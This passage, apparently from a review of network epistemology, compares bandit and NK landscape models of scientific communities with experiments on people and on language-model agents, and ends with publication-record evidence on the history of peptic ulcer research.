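These figures cover only groups that got the right answer, so they don't show which shape is most reliable. The star reached agreement much faster than the cycle with almost the same number of links, so density alone doesn't determine how long agreement takes. In some denser networks, agreement took longer when links were less evenly distributed, but this unevenness explained only about 6% of the variation. All of these networks were artificial, so the comparison doesn't show how the model would behave on the links of an actual research field.

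Economists have found a similar dependence in models of social learning, which include the cascade with marbles. *Information Aggregation and Social Networks* (2026) traces the advantages of sparse and dense networks to one trade-off. People who see fewer of their predecessors respond more to their own information, which makes their choices more informative to others. But a community also needs to be able to overturn a mistaken consensus when strong evidence appears. Which of these matters more depends on the kind of information people receive.

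### How much the fragility matters

Rosenstock and her colleagues think their results should make us at least somewhat less confident that networks affect real communities in this way. The models are so simplified that nobody can be sure which settings correspond to a given field. In their 2016 draft, they went further and called reducing communication "a robustly poor recommendation". They also pointed out that a community can't know in advance how much its theories differ, because that is what it is trying to learn.

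The published paper is milder but still prefers other remedies. Having researchers ignore some of the data seems perverse when data are scarce. A field could instead rely on people who keep investigating both theories, or set standards for how much data anyone needs before accepting or rejecting a theory. The results on tests per round support setting such standards. A minimum sample size works like running more tests per round, because it prevents people from giving up on a theory after a short run of bad luck, and everyone can still see all the data.

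Frey and Šešelja are more sceptical. They argue that even if Zollman's model shows how a community might go wrong, as its defenders can say, a mere possibility may teach us nothing. Their example is Pfleiderer's joke model, which ignores liver disease, drunk driving and lost jobs and concludes that people should drink alcohol all day. In their view, a surprising result is informative only if it still holds when the modeller replaces the unrealistic assumptions that matter for the case at hand.

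This is a fair demand of anyone using the model to explain a particular episode or to reorganise a field. It is too strict for the more modest claim that sharing more data does not always help, which needs only one coherent counterexample. Some of the models' results are also less fragile than others. Rosenstock and her colleagues found that transient diversity was needed in all the models they discussed, while sparse networks had an advantage in only some.

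| Conditions | Advantage of the cycle over the complete network |
|---|---|
| Ten agents, 1,000 tests per round, gap of 0.001 | Strong: about eight percentage points |
| The same with a gap of 0.01 | Weak: less than two points, but larger with fewer tests per round |
| The same with a gap of 0.025 or more | Absent |
| 100 agents, 1,000 tests per round, gap of 0.001 | Weak: less than one point, and agreement takes about 100 times as long |
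| Eight agents with highly variable payoffs who explore in 5% of rounds | Present, but weaker as the better option becomes easier to recognise |
| The same agents exploring in 35% of rounds | Reversed: the complete network earns more |
| Improving theories, with scientists who wait ten rounds before switching or require a margin of 0.1 | Absent or reversed, measured by time to agreement |

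## Searching among many possible solutions

In the bandit models, researchers choose between two theories, or at most a handful. Many research problems have far more possible answers, and the answers resemble one another. A chemist designing a drug can change one part of a molecule, and the new molecule will often behave much like the old one. Landscape search models represent such problems. Zollman describes them as often having hundreds or thousands of options arranged in a mathematical space, each of which gives a payoff to anyone who tries it.

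If we picture the payoff as height, the options form a landscape. The simplest way to search it is hill climbing, which means making a small change and keeping it if the payoff goes up. On a smooth landscape with a single peak, hill climbing reaches the top from any starting point. A rugged landscape has many peaks with valleys between them. Someone who climbs one of the lower peaks gets stuck there, because every small change lowers the payoff.

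### Building a rugged landscape

Many of these models use NK landscapes, which the biologist Stuart Kauffman developed to study evolution. A solution is a string of *N* digits, each 0 or 1, so there are 2^*N* possible solutions. Each digit contributes to the payoff an amount that depends on its own value and the values of *K* other digits. The computer draws a random contribution between 0 and 1 for every combination of those values, and a solution's payoff is the average of its *N* contributions.

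When *K* is 0, each digit has a better setting regardless of the others, so a searcher can set them one at a time and reach the best solution. When *K* is larger, changing one digit also alters what other digits contribute, so improving one digit's contribution can reduce theirs.

In this example *N* = 3 and *K* = 2, so each contribution depends on all three digits:

| Solution | Contributions of the three digits | Payoff |
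|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0.7, 0.5, 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 001 | 0.2, 0.6, 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 010 | 0.5, 0.1, 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 011 | 0.6, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 101 | 0.3, 0.8, 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 110 | 0.1, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 111 | 0.8, 0.9, 0.7 | 0.8 |

An agent at 000 has a payoff of 0.6. Changing one digit would take her to 001, 010 or 100, which are all worse, so she stops. The best solution is 111, but to get there she would have to change all three digits at once.

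Larger problems can have many of these traps. If every digit depends on all the others, the payoffs of different solutions are unrelated, and a solution has a 1 in (*N* + 1) chance of being better than all *N* solutions that differ from it by one digit. On average, there are two such solutions with three digits and 2,048 with fifteen.

### The hare and the tortoise

Lazer and Friedman (2005), in *The Parable of the Hare and the Tortoise*, asked how a group's network affects its search of such a landscape. They published the study in 2007 as *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation*, with groups of 100 agents and landscapes with *N* = 20 and *K* = 5, which have just over a million solutions. Each agent starts with a random solution. In each round:

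1. She looks at her neighbours' solutions and their payoffs.
2. If the best of these is better than her own, she copies it.
3. Otherwise she changes one digit of her own solution at random, and keeps the change if it raises her payoff.

Lazer and Friedman also rescaled the payoffs, dividing each by the highest on the landscape and raising the result to the eighth power. This makes most solutions mediocre and only a few very good. In the three-digit example, 000 is 75% as good as 111 before rescaling but only about 10% as good afterwards.

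They call a network efficient if information spreads through it quickly. On rugged landscapes, efficient networks (the hare of their title) did better early on, and inefficient ones (the tortoise) did better in the long run. In the 2007 version, moderately connected groups also did best over intermediate periods, so the best network depends on how long a community can search.

The copying rule explains much of this. In a complete network of 100 agents, everyone copies the best starting solution in the first round, and the other 99 solutions are lost. All 100 agents then try changes to the same solution, which has only 20 digits to change. If the agents stood in a circle and saw only their two neighbours, the best starting solution would take 50 rounds to reach the far side. The agents there would spend that time improving other solutions, some of which might lead to a better result.

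Copying can hurt the group even when it helps the copier. Suppose one agent is at 000 in the three-digit example, with a payoff of 0.6, and another is at 011, with 0.5. If the second agent can see the first, she copies 000 and gains 0.1, but then both are stuck. If she can't, she tries changing her own digits and has a one-in-three chance of finding 111 each round. If a chain of intermediaries delayed news of 000 long enough for her to make three tries, she would have about a 70% chance of finding 111 first. Her discovery could then travel back along the chain to the first agent.

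### What people copy

These agents always copy the best solution they can see. Barkoczi and Galesic (2016), in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, found that a different copying rule can reverse the result. They simulated 100 agents for 200 rounds on landscapes with *N* = 15, running each combination of settings 1,000 times. In each round, an agent looks at a few randomly chosen contacts, usually three. Depending on the rule, it considers either the best solution among them or the most common one. The agent adopts that solution only if it beats its current one, and otherwise tries changing one digit.

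Barkoczi and Galesic call the second rule conformity, but unlike Weatherall and O'Connor's conformists, their agents never accept a worse solution to fit in.

On rugged landscapes with *K* = 7, inefficient networks did better when agents copied the best solution, and efficient networks did better when they copied the most common one. Barkoczi and Galesic measured a network's efficiency by its diameter, the number of links between the two agents who are furthest apart. Across ten networks, the correlation between diameter and average payoff was 0.83 when agents copied the best solution and −0.77 when they copied the most common one. In nine of the ten networks, every agent had 19 contacts, so most of these differences came from how the links were arranged.

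Copying the most common solution slows the spread of new discoveries. If 5% of a large, well-mixed group hold an excellent solution, someone who looks at three people has about a 14% chance of seeing it at least once, which is enough if she copies the best solution she sees. If she copies the most common one, she has to see it at least twice, and the chance of that is only about 0.7%. At the start almost everyone holds a different solution, so there is no most common one to copy and nearly everyone explores. Barkoczi and Galesic suggest that a group does well when it combines a copying rule that spreads solutions quickly with a slow network, or a rule that encourages exploration with a fast one.

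Copying the most common of three solutions gave better long-run results than copying the best, in every network. It also did better than searching alone, so groups needed to spread good solutions as well as explore. In the complete network, agents using this more successful rule ended up with several different solutions, while those who copied the best all settled on one. On smooth landscapes, every rule eventually led agents to the peak, and copying the best solution got them there fastest.

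Everyone in a simulated group follows the same rule, whereas a real field presumably has a mixture of rules. Barkoczi and Galesic wanted to explain why efficient networks did better in a laboratory experiment, contrary to Lazer and Friedman's simulations. They suggest that the experiment's participants favoured popular solutions, though they don't know exactly what rules people used.

### A needle in a haystack

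The shape of the landscape matters too. *Scientific Networks on Data Landscapes*, by Grim, Singer and colleagues, uses a much simpler landscape, in which every hypothesis is a number between 0 and 1. The number might be the dose of a drug, and the height the share of patients who recover. The landscape has a broad hump that rises to 0.85 and a narrow spike, the right answer, at 0.95.

Grim and colleagues measured a question's difficulty by its "fiendishness." If a given number of researchers are scattered at random over the landscape, fiendishness is the probability that the one who starts highest is not on the slopes of the highest peak. Grim's team made questions harder by curving the spike's slopes more sharply, which they controlled with an exponent.

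Each of their agents moves about halfway towards her neighbours' best hypothesis, with some random error. She doesn't try small changes of her own, so she can discover something new only while moving towards somebody else's position. The table shows how often groups of 50 found the spike within 100 rounds.

| Position of the spike | Difficulty exponent | Cycle | Complete network |
|---|---|---|---|
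| Off-centre | 2 | over 70% | just over 20% |
| Off-centre | 3 | 60% | 18% |
| In the centre | 2 | over 95% | just over 25% |
| On a landscape without edges | 1 | about 80% | 48% |
| On a landscape without edges | 1.5 | about 60% | about 32% |

On the off-centre landscape, the gap between networks narrowed as questions became very hard. Fewer links don't help much if hardly anyone finds the answer in any network. In the bandit model, by contrast, the Zollman effect disappears when questions are easy and nearly every group succeeds.

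Moving the spike to the centre did not change the question's fiendishness, but it made the question much easier for agents in a cycle. An agent at 0.1 who moves halfway towards a neighbour at 0.9 lands close to 0.5. If the spike is there, she finds it by accident, and if it is at 0.4, she jumps over it. These long jumps soon stop in a complete network, because everyone heads for the same place and the distances between agents roughly halve each round. The spike's position also changed the ranking of other networks. A star did better than a square grid when the spike was off-centre and worse when it was central.

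Grim and colleagues argue that this dependence on position is not just an artefact, since some good ideas do lie between two popular ones. But the dependence makes the percentages a poor guide to real fields, because nobody knows in advance where the best answer is.

The cycle was also the slowest network to agree. In larger simulations of 1,000 agents with ten neighbours each on average, the time to agreement closely followed the average number of steps between agents. The success rate was above 90% however the links were arranged, and did not follow that distance. As in the bandit model, a large group is fairly reliable even without a special network.

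### Partly separate groups

The landscape models suggest that a community needs some separation to explore and some contact to spread what it finds. One way to provide both is to divide the community into close-knit groups with a few links between them. Jonard, Reijula and Marengo (2024), in *Group problem solving*, took this idea from organisational research and tested it in a bandit model where each agent tries one of two options per round, with success rates of 0.5 and 0.49. They measured the share of agents using the better option after 2,000 and 10,000 rounds.

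They began with random networks and varied size and density separately. After 2,000 rounds, the sparsest networks were best for communities of up to eight. In communities of 12 or more, accuracy peaked at a density of about 0.35. After 10,000 rounds, the sparsest networks were best for communities of up to 12, and the peak for larger ones had moved to about 0.2. Very sparse networks therefore do worse partly because they need more time, as with Zollman's stubborn agents.

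Networks with similar average results can also carry very different risks. With 48 agents and 2,000 rounds, the sparsest networks and those with a density of 0.78 both averaged about 80% of agents on the better option. In the sparse networks, most agents were right in nearly every run. In the dense ones, the whole community was right in about three runs out of four and wrong in the rest. A funder who needed to avoid a complete failure would have good reason to prefer the sparse network, even though it left some researchers on the worse option.

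Jonard and colleagues then divided 96 agents into close-knit groups and moved some of the links to randomly chosen agents. The first few links between groups improved accuracy greatly, but further ones soon added little. Groups of 12, 16 or 24 did best when about a tenth of the links were moved. With that many links, a group that settles on the worse option can learn from the others, but the groups don't influence each other so early that they all make the same mistake.

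They call for modesty, concluding that the conditions and mechanisms of the effect are not yet fully understood. Fewer links helped under some conditions and did harm under others, and laboratory evidence is mixed. Their simulations do suggest that recommending fewer links is too crude for a large community, whose members may need many links within their own groups and some beyond them.

### When everyone's information is correct

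Transient diversity helps with difficult problems in both families of models. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that a group can increase this diversity by trying a wider range of solutions or by slowing the spread of the current favourite.

But premature agreement has a different cause in each family of models. Zollman's agents abandon the better theory because chance results mislead them. In the landscape models, agents see the exact payoff of every solution they or their neighbours hold. The agent who moved from 011 to 000 was right that 000 was better. Her only mistake was leaving a solution from which she could have reached one better than both.

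More data would therefore not have helped her. A minimum sample size helps in the bandit model, but not for a group on a local peak, whose members already know exactly how good their solution is. They can keep exploring after they agree, as Lazer and Friedman's agents do, and still find nothing better, because every small change makes their solution worse. To escape, somebody has to make a large change that will probably fail, or start again from a different solution.

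This kind of mistake is also harder to notice. After a community drops theory B, its members still know that B exists, and a sceptic can propose another test. But a community on a local peak may never have tried the best solution, so its members may not know that it exists.

Real researchers rarely know exactly how good their own approach is, and the landscape models, unlike the bandit models, leave out this uncertainty. Grim and colleagues say that modellers could easily add it. They object that bandit models treat theories as unrelated, so nobody can move to a nearby idea or find a new one between two old ones. A real field can have both problems at once if unlucky results put researchers off one approach while they gather around small variations on another.

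## Experiments with people and with language models

Experimenters can test some of these models by giving people a problem and deciding who sees whose attempts. Most network experiments that involve searching for a solution use landscape search. Some have found that sparse or roundabout networks do better, and others found the reverse.

### Guessing numbers and looking for oil

Mason, Jones and Goldstone (2008), in *Propagation of innovations in networked groups*, had groups of people guess numbers. A hidden function gave each number a score, and players saw their neighbours' scores as well as their own. In one experiment two solutions were equally good, but the members of a group still tended to gather around one of them. Bala and Goyal's theory predicts something similar for two equally good methods when everyone can see everyone else's results.

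In further experiments, summarised in *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2026), the best network depended on the landscape. Densely connected groups did best on smooth landscapes, where good solutions only needed to spread. As the landscapes became more rugged, groups did better in networks like the lattice, where each person is linked only to a few near neighbours. This agrees with the landscape models. But a lattice has both fewer links and longer paths than a complete network, so comparing the two can't show which difference matters.

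Winter Mason and Duncan Watts published a larger experiment in 2012 that tested Lazer and Friedman's prediction that inefficient networks do better on hard problems. Groups of sixteen people, recruited online, searched a two-dimensional map for hidden oil. In each of fifteen rounds, every player picked a point, learned its score, and saw where their three neighbours in the network had looked and what they had scored. The experiment used eight networks. Every player had three neighbours in each, but some networks had long chains between distant players. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (He, Kuhlman and Deng, 2026) gives the average number of steps between two players as 2.20 in the most efficient network and 3.87 in the least efficient.

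The efficient networks did better in Mason and Watts's experiment. *Copy or collaborate?* (2025), a simulation study, quotes Mason and Watts as concluding that these networks performed "unambiguously better". But some later work cites the experiment for the opposite finding. Hemmatian and colleagues list it as evidence that inefficient networks help with complex problems, and Zollman includes it among experiments showing that limiting information can sometimes improve a group's performance.

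The word "decentralized" may have caused some of the confusion, because it can be mistaken for "sparse". In the abstract of a talk that apparently describes the same experiment, Mason (2011) reported that decentralized networks were best for the group. If everyone has three links, a decentralized network is no sparser than any other, and it probably has shorter paths because it has fewer bottlenecks.

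He and colleagues reanalysed 232 games from the original experiment. Each extra step of average distance between players lowered the average payoff by 4.65 points per round, a difference of nearly eight points between the most and least efficient networks. If distance had no effect, a result this strong would occur about 1% of the time when each game is treated as a separate observation, but about 8% of the time when only the eight network averages are compared. "Unambiguously" therefore seems a little strong as a claim about networks in general, but the experiment does not support the idea that inefficient networks are better.

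Mason and Watts's experiment also doesn't test density, because all eight networks have 24 of the 120 possible links among 16 people, a density of 0.2. Its results therefore neither support nor contradict Zollman's claim that groups with fewer links are more reliable.

### Why the results conflict

One explanation is that people don't copy the way Lazer and Friedman's agents do. Those agents immediately make an exact copy of the best solution they can see. Mason and Watts thought that their players copied only partially and with errors, and that this preserved enough variety for fast communication to help. In the data that He and colleagues reanalysed, 54% of people's choices were very close to a point a neighbour had just tried. The average distance between players fell from 43 units to 10 on a map about 100 units wide, so the groups never completely converged.

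Barkoczi and Galesic suggested that the players favoured popular solutions, which makes efficient networks perform better in simulations. *Copy or collaborate?* proposes that people also combine their different skills to find solutions that none of them could reach alone. In its simulations, inefficient networks did better when agents mostly copied, and efficient ones when agents mostly collaborated. Groups that only copied often did worse than the same number of people working alone. This proposal may describe real teams well, but it fits the oil game less well, because the players could see only one another's choices and payoffs. Mason and Watts also found that networked groups generally did better than equal numbers of people working alone, although the most obvious way for players to use the network was to copy.

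The length of the game also matters. Lazer and Friedman's efficient networks led early and fell behind only in the long run. The oil game lasted fifteen rounds, and every round counted towards the score. If news travels one step per round, it reaches the average player about 1.7 rounds sooner in the most efficient network than in the least efficient, which is more than a tenth of the game. Nobody knows whether the inefficient networks would have caught up over a hundred rounds.

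The tasks also differ. A player who finds some oil can expect more nearby, and she can see on the map which areas nobody has tried. Lazer and Friedman's agents have no such map as they search among a million strings of twenty digits.

In *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, Brackbill and Centola (2020) recruited 180 data scientists for a competition and put them in teams of 10 or 20 to work on statistical modelling problems. In each trial, a team with an efficient network and a team with an inefficient one worked on the same problem. The paper reports that the inefficient network did significantly better in every trial, and that by the end the teams with inefficient networks had found better solutions, comparing each team's best. Participants adopted another person's solution only if it was better than their own, which is close to Lazer and Friedman's copying rule.

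This experiment is the closest of these to ordinary research, since the participants had relevant training and the problems resembled their work. The networks differed in density as well as path length, so the result can't be attributed to either alone. The participants also received a score for each solution, whereas researchers choosing between two theories rarely get such a clear answer. In the bandit model, premature consensus arises because the answers are unclear.

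### Working apart and then comparing

In a 2016 experiment, Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd gave groups a problem in which the most valuable discoveries combined two separately developed lines of work. Hemmatian and colleagues report that partly connected groups were better than fully connected ones at making these discoveries. People in the fully connected groups tended to learn from whoever was doing best, which reduced the variety of solutions.

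Suppose, for example, that each of two lines takes four steps to develop, and that only the finished products can be combined. After two steps, the first line scores slightly higher. If all six members of a group can see this, they may all move to the first line and finish it, leaving nothing to combine it with. If three of them can't see it, those three may finish the second line while the others finish the first, and a single contact between the two halves of the group is then enough to combine the products.

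Neither line in this experiment was a mistake. Two rival theories of a disease, however, may have nothing worth combining, and a community working on both must eventually drop one. The experiment therefore supports partial separation for problems whose solutions have several parts, but it doesn't show how well a partly separated group would choose between incompatible theories.

In an experiment published in 2018, Ethan Bernstein, Jesse Shore and David Lazer had people in groups of three look for the shortest route through a set of cities. Members of some groups could always see one another's solutions, members of others never could, and the rest could only at intervals. Constant contact raised the average quality of the solutions but made it less likely that anyone would find the best route. Groups with intermittent contact found the best route about as often as people working alone, and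 their average solution was about as good as that of groups in constant contact. He and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that breaks in communication restore independent exploration.

This fits the case for the temporary isolation that Wu and O'Connor allow, as in the black-hole imaging project. A simulated community can get a similar benefit from a sparse network, but breaks are easier to arrange because nobody has to decide permanently who may talk to whom. Hemmatian and colleagues also cite Almaatouq and colleagues (2020), whose work suggests that a network that gradually becomes denser, with members exploring independently at first and pooling their findings later, can do better than any fixed one.

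The route-finding groups were very small, and their members either saw each other's work or didn't, so the experiment doesn't show which pattern of links would suit a larger group. It also doesn't show how long the breaks should be in a field where one study takes a year. Participants could tell how long a route was as soon as they had drawn it, so a short break was enough for them to make progress on their own.

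### Estimates and announcements

Some experiments involve estimation rather than search. Each participant makes an estimate, sees her neighbours' estimates, and may revise her own. The standard model assumes that people repeatedly average what they see. Under this assumption, everyone in a connected network ends up with the same answer, but well-connected people have more influence on it.

Suppose that five people form a star, in which the person in the centre sees everyone's estimates and the other four see only hers and their own. If everyone repeatedly replaces their estimate with the average of those they can see, including their own, the central person's first guess eventually contributes 38% of the group's answer, and each of the others' first guesses contributes 15%. In a complete network, each would contribute 20%. If the central person's first guess is 100 too high and the other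 four are right, the group's answer ends up 38 too high in the star and 20 too high in the complete network.

Experiments by Brandts, Giritligil and Weber (2015) and by Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), both of which Zollman reviews, confirmed that group estimates lean towards the first guesses of people with more connections. In the averaging model, the complete network should therefore be among the most accurate if everyone starts out equally reliable. But in one of their experiments, Jönsson, Hahn and Olsson (2015) found that a small-world network, which has mostly local links and a few long ones, produced smaller errors than a complete network, both for individuals and for the group.

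This is an advantage for a sparser network, but it can't be the Zollman effect. No new evidence arrived after the participants had made their first estimates, so nobody could stop the flow of evidence about a theory by dropping it. The result does show that people aren't simply averaging. The sparser network may have an advantage because seeing many opinions too early makes people's mistakes more alike. Hemmatian and colleagues note an experiment by Lorenz and colleagues (2011) in which people who saw one another's answers gave a narrower range of answers and became overconfident.

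Researchers have also studied information cascades in experiments like the marble task. Zollman's review finds that groups largely behave as the theory predicts and fail to use all the information their members receive, although very long cascades may behave differently. The evidence about individuals is more mixed. Some people announce what their own marbles suggest even when they should follow the earlier announcements, which helps the people after them by giving them new information. But people also fail to realise that late announcements in a cascade carry no information, so they grow more confident as the cascade gets longer.

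In one of these experiments, people did not always break the cascade even when they received evidence strong enough that they should have. In another, people who had to pay for private information bought it more often than the theory recommends. This second finding suggests that people overvalue finding things out for themselves, which is a small reason to doubt that they are as myopic as Zollman's agents. However, buying a hint in a laboratory is a much smaller sacrifice than spending five years on an unpopular theory.

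### The missing bandit experiment

None of these experiments tests the two-theory bandit model on different networks. Zollman's review cites several studies of how people explore alone, including in bandit problems, but describes the search experiments on networks as landscape-style problems.

In a recent study by Agranov, Gillen and Persitz (2026), participants in medium-sized groups repeatedly guessed an unknown fact. Each could use a private signal and her neighbours' past guesses. People reacted too little to new information, and they imitated better-informed neighbours less than they should have. Networks with influential people at the centre performed poorly even when the signals were accurate, and taking private signals away from the central people improved the results. Without signals of their own, the central people presumably had to rely on what others said, so they passed on that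 information instead of overriding it with their own.

These results resemble Bala and Goyal's example of the royal family, whose bad luck misled everyone who could see it. But the participants shared guesses, not evidence. Also, unlike in the bandit model, a wrong guess did not stop anyone from getting evidence about the right answer.

The landscape experiments can't fill this gap. Their players leave a good area because they have seen a better one, so the experiments don't measure how often people would abandon the better of two theories after a run of unlucky results.

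A faithful test of Zollman's first model would need more than 3,100 people. An experimenter would need about 156 groups of ten for each network to have an 80% chance of detecting the eight-point gap between the cycle and the complete network at the usual 5% significance level. By comparison, Mason and Watts's data contain 29 games per network. Each person would also have to report the results of 1,000 tests per round, so a computer would have to run the tests, and the participants would need the patience to play for a very long time.

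Testing the assumptions separately would be easier. An experimenter could give people deliberately unlucky early results with the better of two options, then measure how many kept trying it and whether they did so more often when they observed fewer colleagues. If most people returned to the neglected option out of curiosity, the danger in the simulations would look much less serious for groups like theirs. If hardly anyone did, a further experiment on whether the network changed how often groups failed would be worthwhile.

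### Language models looking for the peak

Language-model agents make large experiments cheaper. They can play thousands of games, and an experimenter can control everything they see. In 2026, He and colleagues gave Mason and Watts's task to groups of sixteen agents, all running gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. The study used the same eight networks but 60 new landscapes, because the original ones were not publicly available. Each agent saw its own past choices and payoffs and those of its three neighbours.

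In almost every game, all the agents started at the exact centre of the map, which accounted for 7,677 of their 7,680 first choices. He and colleagues then added one sentence to the first-round instructions, telling each agent to pick a random point, and the average payoff rose by 9.4 points per round. By comparison, the difference between the most and the least efficient networks was less than three points.

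For comparison, they ran two versions of a statistical search program on the same networks. The program estimates the payoff of untried points from the points already seen, and weighs a likely high payoff against the value of learning more.

| Players | Choices close to a neighbour's last choice | Correlation between copying and payoff | Average distance between players at the end | Change in payoff per extra step of network distance |
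|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in the original experiment | 54% | 0.69 | 10 | −4.65 |
| Language models with the default instructions | 77% | 0.25 | 2 to 3 | −0.41 (not significant) |
| Language models with random first choices | 86% | 0.42 | 2 to 3 | −1.37 |
| Statistical search programs | 74–75% | 0.87–0.90 | 2 to 3 | −0.99 to −1.26 |

The payoff changes for people aren't directly comparable with the others because the landscapes were different, but the direction is the same. Efficient networks did better whenever the players started in different places. He and colleagues looked for the advantage that Lazer and Friedman predict for inefficient networks on more rugged landscapes, and found no sign of it.

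A network can slow the loss of variety, but if all sixteen agents start at the same point, as in the default groups, there is none to lose. Random first choices introduced variety, and the network's effect became measurable.

Even then, the effect was temporary. By the last round, path length made no detectable difference to the payoffs of any of the artificial players, because nearly all of them had gathered in one place, often not the best one. Language models with random starts found a point within one unit of the highest possible payoff in 62–76% of games, depending on difficulty, compared with 25–54% for the default groups and 91–99% for the search programs. Every network again had a density of 0.2, so this experiment did not test the effect of adding links.

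It also concerns only one language model with one set of instructions. As He and colleagues note, the behaviour of language models differs substantially between generations, and a newer model might well spread out without being told to. They cite research by Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2024) in which language models given bandit problems did not explore reliably unless the instructions helped them to. If such agents abandoned the better theory in Zollman's model, it would be hard to tell whether the network or the language model was the cause.

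### Changing only what agents can see

*Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (Ilami and Heydari, 2026) did vary density. Ten copies of qwen2.5:7b, a much smaller model, played six games of 20 rounds each. By default, each agent knew only its own history and an anonymous summary of how the group had done in the previous round. Ilami and Heydari added between 0 and 90 one-way links, the maximum for ten agents, so density ranged from 0 to 1. Each link let one agent see another's past choices. Everything else stayed the same, and the agents could not send messages.

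More links made the agents respond more strongly to one another's choices. Whether this helped depended on the game:

- In a bandit game and a game that required the group to reach a target sum, payoffs tended to rise with the number of links.
- In a game where success required everyone to cooperate, the agents cooperated almost regardless of what they could see.
- In two games that tempted agents to contribute less than their share, and one in which they had to avoid crowding the same venue, payoffs tended to fall. In one of the contribution games, the group did best with no links at all.

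None of the curves rose or fell steadily. Ilami and Heydari describe the pattern as a regularity across their six games, not a general law.

The group did better in the bandit game when its members saw more, but this is not clear evidence against the Zollman effect. In this game, one agent's trial of an unknown option informs everyone, whether or not they are linked. Links add only information about what each agent chose, not their payoffs. Agents in a group with no links therefore still learn from each other, whereas in Zollman's model they would be isolated. The scoring also rewards speed, because a payoff in the last round counts for only about 38% as much as one in the first. A sparse network that found the better option more often but later could still have scored worse.

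Ilami and Heydari also compared four arrangements of 40 links. One had two tightly knit groups joined by a narrow bridge, similar to the partial separation that helped in some landscape models. The arrangement hardly mattered in the bandit and the two coordination games. In the other three games, the divided network was reliably the worst because it let harmful behaviour become established within a group. Fewer links worked better in other experiments with language models. Hemmatian and colleagues list a 2025 study by Shen and colleagues in which moderately sparse networks were best.

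Neither 2026 experiment is a good stand-in for a human research community. Human researchers remember years of work, disagree about what counts as a good result, and worry about their careers. The agents in He and colleagues' study make each choice in a fresh call to the model, which receives the past as a list of numbers. They have no laboratory to refit when they switch theories, and no reason except the score to defend a theory.

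The most important difference is that the language-model agents are copies of one another. In the bandit model, large groups are unlikely to abandon the better theory because their members start with different credences. If every agent in a complete network starts with a credence of 0.6 and each round brings only a little evidence, the chance of abandoning the better theory is about 67%, whether there are ten agents or a hundred. An experimenter can easily add more copies of a language model, but they won't protect the group as more researchers with different opinions would.

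## Evidence from the history of medicine and from publication records

A scientific community can stay wrong for decades. No laboratory experiment can reproduce this, so philosophers have looked to history for examples of premature consensus. The central example in network epistemology has been the search for the cause of peptic ulcers, which are sores in the lining of the stomach or upper intestine.

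### The standard story

Zollman opened his 2010 paper with the case of ulcers. In the 1870s, researchers proposed two causes at almost the same time, bacteria and excess stomach acid. By 1900, researchers had reported spiral bacteria in the stomachs of humans or other mammals at least four times. In 1915, doctors first relieved ulcer symptoms with antacids. According to Zollman, researchers were still considering both theories in the middle of the twentieth century.

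In 1954 Eddy Palmer, a prominent American gastroenterologist, published a study of stomach tissue from 1,180 people. He found no bacteria and concluded that the bacteria seen earlier were contamination. On the standard account, his colleagues believed him and dropped the bacterial theory. A Greek doctor, John Lykoudis, began treating ulcer patients with antibiotics in 1958, apparently with great success, but he couldn't get his results published and the authorities eventually fined him.

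In 1979 Robin Warren saw bacteria in a human stomach. He and Barry Marshall later showed that one species, *Helicobacter pylori*, was the main cause of ulcers. Marshall had so much trouble convincing people that he drank a solution of the bacteria, fell ill and cured himself with antibiotics. According to *Towards an explanatory and computational theory of scientific discovery* (2009), their theory became generally accepted only after 1994. They won a Nobel Prize in 2005.

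Palmer had used the wrong stain. Šešelja and Straßer explain in *Heuristic Reevaluation of the Bacterial Hypothesis of Peptic Ulcer Disease* that he used haematoxylin and eosin, which show the structure of tissue well, while Warren and Marshall used silver, which shows the bacteria. Zollman names a different stain but agrees that Palmer's was unsuitable. He blames neither Palmer, since silver would have been an odd choice for stomach tissue at the time, nor the researchers who trusted a large, careful study over a few small reports. He thinks Palmer's study was too influential, and that somebody might have gone on looking for bacteria if fewer people had read it or found it convincing.

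Treating ulcers with antacids produces little evidence about bacteria, which seems to suit the bandit model, but Palmer's mistake was of a different kind from those in Zollman's simulations. Simulated researchers get misleading results by chance, so more tests of the same kind will eventually correct them. If Palmer's method had revealed bacteria in even 1% of people, his chance of finding none among 1,180 would have been about seven in a million, so bad luck does not explain his result. The field needed somebody to try a different stain, because another thousand biopsies with the same one would probably have made the wrong conclusion more convincing.

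### What researchers were publishing before Palmer

The standard story also requires that people were still pursuing the bacterial theory in 1954. To check this, Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, searched the medical database PubMed for English-language articles from 1943 to 1953 indexed under the causes of peptic ulcers. They found 184 papers, could obtain 163, and discarded one that was mislabeled. They then searched the full text of the remaining 162 for "bacter" and "spiroch" (spirochetes are spiral bacteria), and read each passage they found to see whether it concerned the cause of ulcers.

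Only four of the 162 papers mention bacteria as a possible cause. One of them, a 1946 study by Barber and Franklin, took the idea seriously and looked for bacteria in patients during operations. The other three, one of them a book review, only list bacteria among several possible causes. The string "spiroch" doesn't appear in any of the papers, while "acid" appears in 145.

The figure for acid is weaker evidence than it looks, because a paper on ulcers would probably mention stomach acid whatever its author thought caused them. The four papers on bacteria are better evidence. If the bacterial theory had been a serious rival in the decade before Palmer, researchers would probably have published more than one paper investigating it.

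Radomski and colleagues also ran a broader search for papers on peptic ulcers, including papers published after Palmer's:

| Search term, together with "peptic ulcer" | Papers, 1943–1953 | Papers, 1954–1964 |
|---|---|---|
| Words beginning with "bacter" | 10 | 13 |
| Words beginning with "antibiotic" | 2 | 8 |
| Words beginning with "acid" | 71 | 136 |
| "Vagotomy" (an operation that reduces stomach acid) | 234 | 205 |
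| No other term | 2,579 | 3,251 |

About 0.4% of the papers matched "bacter" in each period, so there is no sign of a drop after 1954. Most of the ten earlier papers were not about the bacterial theory. Some concerned infections that followed a perforated ulcer. But this search was much cruder than the first. It found only 71 papers matching "acid", although the word appears in the full text of 145 papers in the smaller collection, so it must have missed most of the papers' text.

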